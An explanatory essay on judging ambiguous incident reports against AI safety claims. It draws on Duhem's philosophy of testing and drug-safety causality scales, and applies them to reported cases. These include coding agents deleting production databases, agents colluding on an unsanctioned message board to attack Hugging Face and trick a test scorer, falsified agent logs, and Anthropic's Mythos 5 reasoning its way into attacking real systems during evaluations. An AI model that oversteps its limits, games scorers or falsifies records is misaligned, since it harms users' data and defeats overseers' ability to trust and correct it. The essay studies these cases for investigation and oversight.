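# How to weigh ambiguous incident reports against an AI safety claim

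## What a safety claim asserts and what an incident report can show

Companies that release AI systems make claims about how safely those systems behave, and users sometimes report incidents that seem to contradict those claims. A report may be accurate, or it may rest on a faulty log, a badly configured machine or a user's mistaken memory, and it is often impossible to tell which in the first days after an incident. A company risks trusting an unsafe system if it dismisses every report, and repeatedly rebuilding its product to correct other people's errors if it accepts them all.

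A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm, or will do so no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. A developer who claims that a tool is safe when a person approves each command has therefore claimed nothing about the tool running alone. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a safety claim holds for a given use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and that other industries followed after their own accidents. Engineers in those industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) urges AI developers to do the same. Considering complaints that arrive after release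 is therefore a normal part of maintaining a safety case.

A report is someone's account that a system failed, and it can be wrong about what happened or why. Public accounts often don't separate the two. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, announced in April 2026 that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs commands on its own) had deleted the firm's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labeled "AI generated", states the loss and its cause, a misinterpreted task, in one sentence and with equal confidence, although the founder could see that the data was gone and the misinterpretation was an inference.

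An anomaly is an observation that investigators did not expect given the safety claim and its assumptions. A genuine violation is an event that, once understood, is of the kind the claim rules out or limits. Until investigators can tell whether an anomaly is a genuine violation, they face rival explanations, which are accounts of the report that the evidence has not yet ruled out. Their findings may include a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the safety case, either because the claim is false (a rebutting defeater) or because the evidence does not support it (an undercutting defeater).

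In an invented example, a company says its deployed coding agent deletes data without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, because the agent respects the limits users set. A customer then reports that the agent has wiped a production database. The customer had allowed the agent to erase test copies, and there is some sign that the production database was labeled as a test copy.

### Four kinds of claim

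*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI safety claims into three overlapping types: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. Someone assessing an incident report needs to sort claims by what would count against them instead.

A "never" claim says that a harm will not occur. For example, a published safety-case template discussed by Feakins and colleagues includes the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. One genuine violation refutes a claim of this form, however many uneventful sessions came before it. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. As Reynolds (2018) summarises it in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, no number of agreeing observations can verify a general hypothesis, but a single disagreeing one can falsify it.

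Rate claims are less strict because they only put a ceiling on how often the harm occurs. Testing one means comparing the number of violations with exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred and been noticed. If the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 sessions, nine unauthorised deletions in a million sessions are compatible with the claim, but twenty would be hard to reconcile with it.

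A claim about the model's dispositions concerns how it tends to act and why, e.g. that it respects the limits users set. The model might delete a live database after mistaking it for a scratch copy, or after noting in its reasoning that the database is live and off limits. Even if the damage is identical, the two deletions can bear quite differently on the claim. Assessing the claim therefore requires evidence of why the model acted, which the state of the customer's disk does not provide.

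A safeguard claim is about the protections around the model, such as permission checks and approval steps. If these protections fail to catch a harmful action, that counts against the claim, whatever led the model to take it.

The same explanation of an incident can defend a claim about an AI agent's dispositions and weaken a claim about its safeguards. Amazon's coding agent Kiro is an example. According to a Financial Times report relayed in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers let Kiro carry out changes in December 2025, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also said that Kiro by default "requests authorisation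 before taking any action", according to a repost of the newspaper's text titled *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. If Amazon is right about the cause, the incident is weak evidence about Kiro's dispositions and rather good evidence against the safeguards, which let the change through. The Decoder, drawing on the same newspaper, adds that the engineers needed no second person's approval and that Amazon's cloud division made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same error but objected that an AI agent had made this one. The objection is partly fair, because bad access controls explain why the deletion was possible but not why the agent chose it.

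The company in the invented case has joined a rate claim to a disposition claim with the word "because", but either claim can be false while the other is true. An agent might delete data very rarely for some other reason, such as few users connecting it to a live database. Or it might respect every limit it recognises and still delete data too often, because it often fails to recognise limits.

A safety claim also depends on how its terms are defined. Pierre Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses Édouard Le Roy's argument that no experiment can contradict the law that freely falling bodies accelerate uniformly. Le Roy reasoned that physicists define free fall as uniform acceleration, so a body that falls any other way was not falling freely. A company could protect its claim in the same way by counting any deletion the agent's credentials allowed as permitted. Hardly any wiped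 database would then count against the claim, so it would be of little use to a customer with data to lose. Permission has to mean what the customer authorised, and the company has to set that definition before a complaint arrives.

### Duhem's problem

Popper's asymmetry requires an observation that the hypothesis rules out by itself. Duhem argued that physicists have no such observations, because they never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. One of his examples is an experiment on polarised light. Otto Wiener used F. E. Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which such light vibrates to predict that light and dark bands would appear under certain conditions. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among many other things, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré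 showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring intensity by potential energy instead.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, puts the reasoning in symbols. In a slightly adapted form, let H be the claim and O the behaviour one expects. Let A1 to An be the auxiliary assumptions, which are all the other things that had to be true for O to follow. Then:

If H and A1 and … and An, then O.

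Not O.

Therefore, not (H and A1 and … and An).

The conclusion denies only the conjunction, so at least one of its members is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Gillies thinks that Duhem's point does not hold for every hypothesis in physics. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses can be tested almost directly, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it. Safety claims vary in the same way. "The agent never sends a delete command to a server on this list" is close to what a log records, while "The agent respects the limits that users set" needs more assumptions to connect it to the log. Duhem confined the problem to physics, but later philosophers have mostly held that it affects testing in every field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

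For the wiped database, let H be the disposition claim, read without exceptions, and let O be the statement that no customer reports that the agent wiped a live database. Getting from H to O takes at least five assumptions. If a customer does report a wipe, the failure of any one of these assumptions could explain the report, and so could the failure of H.

| What had to be true | Explanation if it was not | Bearing on the rate claim | Bearing on "respects limits" |
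|---|---|---|---|
| A1: customers report a wipe only when the agent caused one | False report: the data are intact, or something else removed them | None | None |
| A2: nobody with authority asked for the deletion | User instruction: the customer requested or approved it | None, since there was permission | None |
| A3: labels matched the databases | Wrong label: the live database carried a test label | Depends on whether permission covered test copies or anything with a test label | Little |
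| A4: the tools did only what the commands called for | Tool fault: a command that should have been harmless erased data | Depends on whether the claim covers the agent's tools | Little |
| A5: the model read its situation correctly | Honest error: the model had the facts available and treated the deletion as allowed | Adds one violation | Weakens it as a reason for the low rate |
| H: the agent respects limits | Disregard of limits: the model's working registered the limit, and it deleted anyway | Adds one violation | Counts directly against it |

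"Honest" in the fifth row means only that the model's working contains no sign that the model recognised a limit and overrode it. It is not a judgement about the model's character.

The rate claim allows for some violations, so it does not fit the schema exactly. Even if every assumption holds, the claim makes a report like this one improbable but does not rule it out. Any judgement about the claim therefore has to use probabilities.

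### One event, several explanations

The arrival of the report shows only that at least one of the six statements is false, and more than one may be. Something like this happened in July 2026, when a developer lost the contents of a live database while an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was repairing its structure. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that uses a disposable "shadow" database to plan such changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran a command that gave the live database's address as the shadow's, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

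That wording leaves open who supplied the address. If it was already in the developer's settings, this is a case of a wrong label. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news account, reports that the agent itself entered the live address in the command. That points to an error by the model, though he also blames the developer's decision to give it unrestricted access. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes what appears to be the same loss and classes such losses as tool failures, because Prisma's shadow database "gets wiped at the start of every run, with no prompt". Madden was writing on Prisma's own blog to promote a version without a shadow database, so he had an interest in that diagnosis, but his description of the mechanism does not depend on it. The three accounts largely agree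 on the sequence of events but differ over which step to call the cause.

Honest error and disregard of limits are harder to separate. In the PocketOS case, Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) printed what the agent wrote when staff questioned it. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a storage volume from the staging (test) environment would affect only staging, which is an honest error. It also cited a standing rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, and listed the deletion among its breaches of its instructions, which sounds like disregard. Yet the rule as printed concerns commands in git, a version-control program, and the deletion went through the hosting company's interface, so it is debatable whether the rule applied. In any case, an agent's explanation after the fact is only another report. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a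 startup's database* reports that the founder put more of the blame on the hosting company, whose interface erased the volume and its backups in one call without confirmation. International Business Times' *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* mentions other, unnamed commentators who thought that user error could not be ruled out.

### Why an ambiguous report still has value

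Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's denial that refutation can be conclusive does not imply that adjustments elsewhere can always save a hypothesis. On this reading, Duhem's argument does not entitle a company to keep its claim whatever customers report. Saving a hypothesis also means giving up or taking on other assumptions. Poincaré could keep Neumann's hypothesis only by giving up a definite assumption about intensity, and a company that blames a wrong label is claiming that such a label exists, which someone can check.

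Investigators can check some parts of a system more directly than others. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the ailment from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted both with the watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. Investigators of a software incident can examine many parts separately, as a watchmaker would, including the label, the access token, the tool's version and the user's instructions. They have to diagnose the model more as a doctor would, because, as Lee and colleagues note, nobody can yet read the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between evidence that fails to settle a question at present and evidence that could never settle it. Most incident reports start as the first kind and become the second if someone overwrites the logs.

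An incident can weaken the evidence for a safety claim even if it turns out not to be a violation. Suppose the company's log for the session shows no deletion, and investigators establish that the log is wrong. If the company used the same logs to count its safe sessions, some of those sessions may not have been safe, and the evidence for "fewer than 1 in 100,000" is weaker.

Past success in blaming an assumption rather than the theory is a poor guide to the next case. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two who had predicted Neptune, responded in the same way to a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory eventually explained the discrepancy,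 which Gillies points out was less than an eightieth of a degree per century. Duhem left the decision about what to blame to the "good sense" of scientists, for which he offered no rule.

He also warned that a physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". The six explanations for the wiped database may not be complete either, so an investigator should leave room for a seventh. In the July 2026 case, the agent was working from an outdated folder of structural changes, so the rebuilt database lacked two tables. Few people would have thought to include that detail in advance.

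## Establishing what happened

Much of the evidence about a wiped database can disappear within days. Servers overwrite old logs, the customer restores a backup over the damaged disk, and the company may replace the model before anyone has tested it. The first step is therefore to copy the records, before anyone argues about the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats the agent's activity logs, system details, and information about its tools as essential. In the invented case, that means the customer's instructions, the model's working, every command with its time and result, the access tokens, and the labels on the databases. If an engineer corrects a wrong label the next morning without saving the old one, assumption A3 becomes much harder to test.

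Someone then has to check that the event occurred. A customer connected to the wrong server may see an empty database while the real one is intact, and an agent can apologise for a deletion it never made. The original complaint is often little help. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

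People can also be sure that an event happened without knowing its source. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

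Investigators also need to identify the model version and the setup, because one product name can cover several systems. A report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model's name, version and release date, its intended and actual use, how autonomously it ran, and which external tools it was connected to. It has separate boxes for problems with the data, the model, the wider system and the deployment context, so a reporter can describe a bad configuration without calling it a model failure.

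Before choosing an explanation, investigators should list all the rival explanations and note which record would count against each. For example, if a customer's files were deleted, a message from the customer forbidding the deletion would count against the explanation that the customer requested it. People who settle on a cause early tend to collect only the records relevant to that cause, and the others may be gone by the time they change their minds.

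The last step in establishing what happened is to grade how strongly the evidence implicates the system. Drug-safety assessors have done this for decades. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the drug may not be the cause, because the patient was usually ill already and might have been taking other drugs too.

### Two grading methods from drug safety

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sets out six categories, which the centre developed in consultation with national drug-monitoring bodies. Four of them rank the strength of the link between drug and event.

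| Category | Timing | Other causes | Stopping and restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible: the interval is a positive argument for the drug as cause | The patient's diseases and other drugs cannot explain the event | The response to stopping supports the drug as cause; the event returns on restarting, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain the event | The response to stopping is reasonable; restarting is not required |
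| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information on stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable but not impossible | Provide plausible explanations | No requirement |

"Certain" also requires the event to be a specific, recognised disorder or drug effect, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a drug the patient has had before. A less distinctive event does not qualify, even if it returns when the patient takes the drug again.

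The other two categories are for reports that assessors cannot rank. A report is "conditional" (or "unclassified") while assessors are still seeking or examining data they need. A report is "unassessable" if its information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement or verify it.

Most reports are graded "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of those grades, check the criteria, and move up or down a step if the case seems stronger or weaker. The centre warns that the grades cannot accurately measure how likely a link is or prove that one exists.

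*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) replaced this overall judgement with a questionnaire. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. The version below paraphrases the form in LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
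| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced the reaction on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
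| 7. Did tests find the drug at toxic levels in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did the reaction worsen with a higher dose or ease with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

Totals range from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

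The rules for answering matter as much as the points. An assessor may answer "no" to question 5 only after a systematic and complete search for other causes. Otherwise the answer is "do not know", which does not earn the two points given for "no". A "no" to question 4 requires that the patient took the drug again without a reaction. If the patient did not take it again, the score is 0.

### How far assessors agree

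The questionnaire made raters agree much more often in its inventors' own test. Two physicians and four pharmacists first graded 63 suspected reactions by judgement alone, and agreement between them ranged from 38% to 63%. When the same six people used the questionnaire some weeks later, agreement ranged from 83% to 92%. Naranjo and colleagues also reported kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 without the questionnaire and from 0.69 to 0.86 with it.

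Others have had less success with it. LiverTox cites a 2008 Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17.

More explicit rules don't always produce more agreement either. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared the WHO-UMC categories with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo questions. Four experienced raters in Cape Town assessed 48 cases, with two raters using each method on each case. Kappa was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC categories and 0.27 for the flowchart, although both figures are imprecise with so few cases. The tool's developers had reached only 0.43 on 37 published cases, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. The Cape Town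 raters also seemed to have personal leanings. With either method, one favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". A company with only one person grading its incidents will not notice such a leaning.

Reviewers seem to agree more after practicing together. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, three experts applied the WHO-UMC criteria to a few trial cases and missed their target kappa of 0.50 for agreement. After discussing how to read the criteria, they reached 0.641 on new trial cases and 0.762 in the main study. An AI company could have its reviewers practice on old incidents in the same way, before a live complaint gives it a reason to prefer one answer.

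Raters can also agree because a scale barely distinguishes between cases. Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014), in *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria*, had one person grade 913 reactions by both methods. The grades differed in only 45 cases, yet kappa was only 0.143. The assessor graded 99.2% of the reactions "possible" on one scale and 93.9% on the other, so the grades would have matched about 93% of the time by chance. A safety team that calls nearly every report "possible" will also look consistent, but its grades will not help anyone decide which reports to pursue.

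### Carrying the criteria over to AI

The four main criteria have fairly natural counterparts in software. Timing becomes the order of events in the logs, which are usually more precise than a patient's memory. Other causes include people, scripts and other programs with permission to do the same damage. Stopping the drug corresponds to rolling back to an earlier model or withdrawing the agent's access, and restarting it corresponds to a replay, which means running the model again from a recorded point. Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, but a developer can do a replay on a copy of a database without risk to the customer.

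The analogy is weakest where outputs are random. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single clean run is poor evidence that the model did not cause a failure. Rare failures can also seem to stop when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, a hundred times the ceiling in the invented company's claim, and the company rolls back to an older version with the same fault. There is still about a 37% chance that the next 1,000 sessions will pass without an unauthorized deletion, so a quiet period of that length would not prove that the rollback had fixed the fault.

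If a developer silently changes the model or its standing instructions without changing the product's name, an investigator who repeats the task a week later is testing a different system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when users can customise a system or connect it to others, developers may not know the exact configuration involved.

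Missing logs can make it impossible to apply any of the criteria. The right grade is then "unassessable", which describes the state of the records and is not evidence that the agent behaved well. If a company could count such reports as harmless, it would benefit from keeping fewer logs.

With some harms, there is also no change to observe after the system stops. A deleted database, for example, stays deleted when the customer disconnects the agent. The raters in Cape Town had similar trouble with the Liverpool flowchart and said they were unsure how to proceed if the patient had died.

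### Grading the wiped database

On the day the report arrives, its WHO-UMC grade is "conditional", because the company has only the customer's account and is still collecting records. Suppose investigators then confirm that the data are gone and that the agent was working on the customer's servers just before the loss, but have not yet checked who else could have deleted the data. The WHO-UMC grade is now "possible". The Naranjo grade is also "possible", with a score of 3 made up of two points for timing and one for objective evidence.

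If they rule out every other person and program with access, question 5 adds two points, bringing the total to 5, the minimum for "probable". An assessor using the WHO-UMC categories would probably also move up a step, although a strict one might object that there is no response to stopping. "Definite" is very hard to reach. The questions about improvement, placebo, toxic levels and dose hardly apply to a single deletion, so a score of 9 would require a replay that reproduced it, earlier published reports of the same failure, and a similar incident at the same customer.

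The label may have been wrong, but that does not lower either grade. LiverTox does not count a risk factor as an alternative cause, and a label is only a risk factor because it cannot delete anything by itself. The label does affect whether the deletion was a genuine violation. Drug-safety scales assess only whether the drug caused the event, because the question of permission does not apply to a drug. An AI company also has to ask whether the agent had permission and why it acted, and it should grade those questions separately. In the invented case, the agent's involvement could be "probable" while a breach of the customer's limits is only "possible". One overall grade would hide that difference, and either side could quote it misleadingly.

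Neither scale has a criterion for directly observing the cause at work, because doctors seldom can. An activity log, however, might contain the delete command itself, with the agent's credentials and the exact time. If the log is accurate, that would be better evidence of the agent's involvement than anything on the Naranjo form.

### How database editors record uncertainty

Outsiders usually have to judge an incident with much less information. The AI Incident Database catalogues incidents mainly from news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures, and held more than 750 when Paeth and colleagues reviewed it. Its editors define an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". An entry therefore records that someone has made a credible enough allegation, so the number of entries doesn't show how many genuine violations occurred. Readers usually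 can't determine from an entry whether a violation occurred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that this database and the OECD's incident monitor lack activity logs, system details and information about tools.

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as a configuration only the developer knows, and facts that are unattainable because the records never existed or were destroyed. Mandatory reporting could reduce the first kind of gap but not the second. They think causation may be unattainable in some cases, because it depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently.

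The incident database's core editing method does not explicitly address this uncertainty, but some of its annotations do. In a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which had been applied to 188 incidents, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also save the passage they relied on and their reason for the judgement, so later editors can upgrade or downgrade it. A company could keep its own incident file in the same way. For the wiped database, it might mark the loss of the data as "known" and the agent's misreading of a label as "potential".

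### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 attack, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, called for investigations that go well beyond public reports. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review in-depth investigations of the most serious ones. A METR report that May had documented 44 such cases from four developers. Investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models, and a way to search the training data. METR concedes that a full investigation could take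 months, and suggests narrower investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

The investigation that followed was the narrower kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit known software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

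Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Early reports, including The Decoder's, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. Both accounts count against a claim that the agents keep to their assigned tasks, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But the accounts suggest different remedies, because better protection for the answers would do little about agents that want to deceive the scorer.

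This account depended on more access than OpenAI had first planned to give. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They learned only on that last visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent. Their data still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

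OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This is reassuring, but readers cannot check it. Wijk and colleagues were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

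The investigation also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Their findings are therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved over about a week in July, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

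Wijk and colleagues also found falsified passages, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Any investigation that relies on an agent's records should therefore treat their accuracy as an auxiliary assumption. It belongs in the invented case as A6: the log matches what the agent did. If A6 is false, the log can't establish whether the agent sent a delete command, because it could omit a command the agent sent or include one it didn't.

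Investigators can test A6 by comparing the log with a record that the agent could not alter, such as the hosting company's list of the requests it received. Comparing two logs from the same machine is a weaker check, since one fault or one intruder could corrupt both. The model's written reasoning is harder to verify this way, because no outside party keeps a separate record of why it acted.

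## Experiments that separate one explanation from another

When investigators cannot check a model's stated reasons against an outside record, they can still test those reasons by experiment, for example by replaying the incident with one detail changed to see whether the model acts differently. Such a test is worth running only if the rival explanations predict different results. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of a result under one explanation by its probability under another. A result that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and gives no reason to prefer either, however striking it looks.

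Suppose investigators have confirmed that the wiped database was live but labeled as a test database. They still don't know whether the label caused the deletion. The agent may have relied on the label, overlooked other signs that the database was live, or recognized that it was live and off limits and deleted it anyway.

| Test | The label misled the agent | The agent overlooked other signs | The agent disregarded a limit |
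|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent why it deleted the data | Blames the label | Blames the label | May well blame the label |
| Replay with the label corrected | Stops | May delete again | Deletes again |
| Replay with a plain statement, just before the command, that the database is live and off limits | Stops | Stops | Deletes again, at least sometimes |

Asking the agent is the easiest test, but here it does little to distinguish the explanations. Correcting the label helps distinguish the first explanation from the third, and the plain statement helps distinguish the second from the third. Each explanation only makes certain results more likely, so investigators need to run many replays of each kind and compare the rates. Even an agent that stops every time it is given the plain statement is not fully cleared, because a model that ignores hints may still obey a blunt statement.

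### Anthropic's first reading of three intrusions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations that the company runs before releasing a model. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that released versions have. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names Irregular as the company's outside testing partner. Each model had to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

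Forkast quotes Anthropic as saying the events were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In Duhem's terms, Anthropic blamed an auxiliary assumption (that the test was sealed off) rather than the claim about how its models tend to behave. The LessWrong forum post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected to this defence and called for better thinking about what models believe when they engage in motivated reasoning, which leans towards a convenient conclusion.

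Anthropic withdrew its reading six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company admits that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said, and explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The configuration error was still real, and Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened without it. Both the assumption and the claim about the models had failed, so finding the first failure did not show whether there was a second.

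### What Mythos 5 said and what it could recognise

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The investigators mainly read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between actions. This can show which considerations the model raised and when, but models don't always write down everything that affects what they do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% of actions its reasoning treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. In one of the three exceptions, the model noted that a website's defences seemed real and wrote that publishing the package in the real library would be an actual attack and not acceptable. One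 action later, it decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

On its own, this record fits both a model that sincerely thought it was in a simulation and one that had talked itself into thinking so. The investigators therefore showed the same evidence to fresh instances, new copies of the model without the earlier conversation. Given one tool output at a time, the fresh instances judged that 79% came from real systems. This rules out the explanation that Mythos 5 could not recognise the evidence.

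The comparison is weaker as proof of bias. The investigators asked the fresh instances about every output, whereas the original model commented only when it chose to, although it was silent in too few actions (27%) to explain the gap between 79% and 1%. The fresh instances also had no earlier context, so they had presumably not read the instruction saying that the internet was out of reach. A careful person who had been told this by a trusted employer would need more evidence that a website was real than someone who had not. Some of the gap may therefore be reasonable, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

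Follow-up questions can show whether a model's view changes over time. The investigators cut off Mythos 5's transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That figure dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, signs that it was on the real internet accumulated. A model following the evidence should have become more willing to acknowledge real effects, so the decline favours biased reasoning over an honest mistake.

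The wording of such questions affects the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told that its answer was a private note operators would not read. When it conceded some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believes. They could also come from a model that has no settled belief to report.

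### Replays with changed evidence

Investigators can replay an incident after editing what the model has just seen. Unlike questioning, this method does not depend on the model knowing why it acted or reporting the reason truthfully. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it attack less.

Anthropic tried this at two points early in the run, adding details such as genuine-looking security certificates. At the second point, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays without these details and 88% with them. It took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays either way. At the first point, it took such actions more often, in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, and the added details again made no clear difference.

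This is the best evidence against the July reading, because the model's stated belief changed a great deal and its behaviour did not. But the 88% counts replays in which the model wrote that the target *might* be real. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation and was going ahead regardless. That is reckless, but it is different from attacking a target it was certain was real.

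In a further set of replays, the investigators tested the effect of certainty by inserting one line stating that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. In every replay, Mythos 5 then stopped using its original route to publish the package, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This result counts against the harshest explanation, that the model did not care whether it harmed real people. Recklessness fits better, and it also fits better than a sincere mistake, because Mythos 5 had acknowledged some doubt when it originally acted.

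The position of a warning also mattered. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. In the case of the wiped database, a replay with a warning right before the delete command could therefore make the agent look safer than it is. If the customer gave the warning an hour before the deletion, it should appear at the same point in the replay.

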